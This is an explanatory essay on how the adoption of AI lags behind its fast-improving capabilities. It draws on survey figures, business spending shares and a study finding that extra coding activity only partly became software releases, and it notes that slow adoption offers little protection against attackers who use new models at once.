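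People are adopting AI faster than they adopted most technologies, but slowly compared with how fast the models are improving. Pew found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT in the summer of 2023 and 34% in early 2025. METR's trend implies that the length of task the best models could complete grew about twentyfold over the same period. These numbers measure different things, but someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 would have had a very outdated idea of AI by 2025.

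OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense". OpenAI benefits if people use its products more, so it has a reason to emphasise this gap. But OpenAI also underestimated its own technology, expecting AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026, the year AI settled several famous problems in mathematics.

Many businesses have begun to use AI but spend little on it. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, according to Fried. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's products made up less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses. A cheap tool can change a lot of work, but such a small share suggests that most of these companies have not yet reorganised around AI.

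Programmers have adopted AI faster than most people, and even their extra work has only partly reached the public. In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of that extra activity may have improved the software, but downloads did not rise to match.

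People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it. A better model can speed up some of these tasks, but it can't make customers want another app. Other industries face further delays because a hospital or bank may need new rules, contracts and training before it can change how it works.

This delay in adoption gives workers and employers more time to adjust, though much of the change from existing models would continue even if developers stopped releasing new ones. But the delay gives little protection against cyberattacks, because one skilled attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while thousands of organisations may take months to repair their software.
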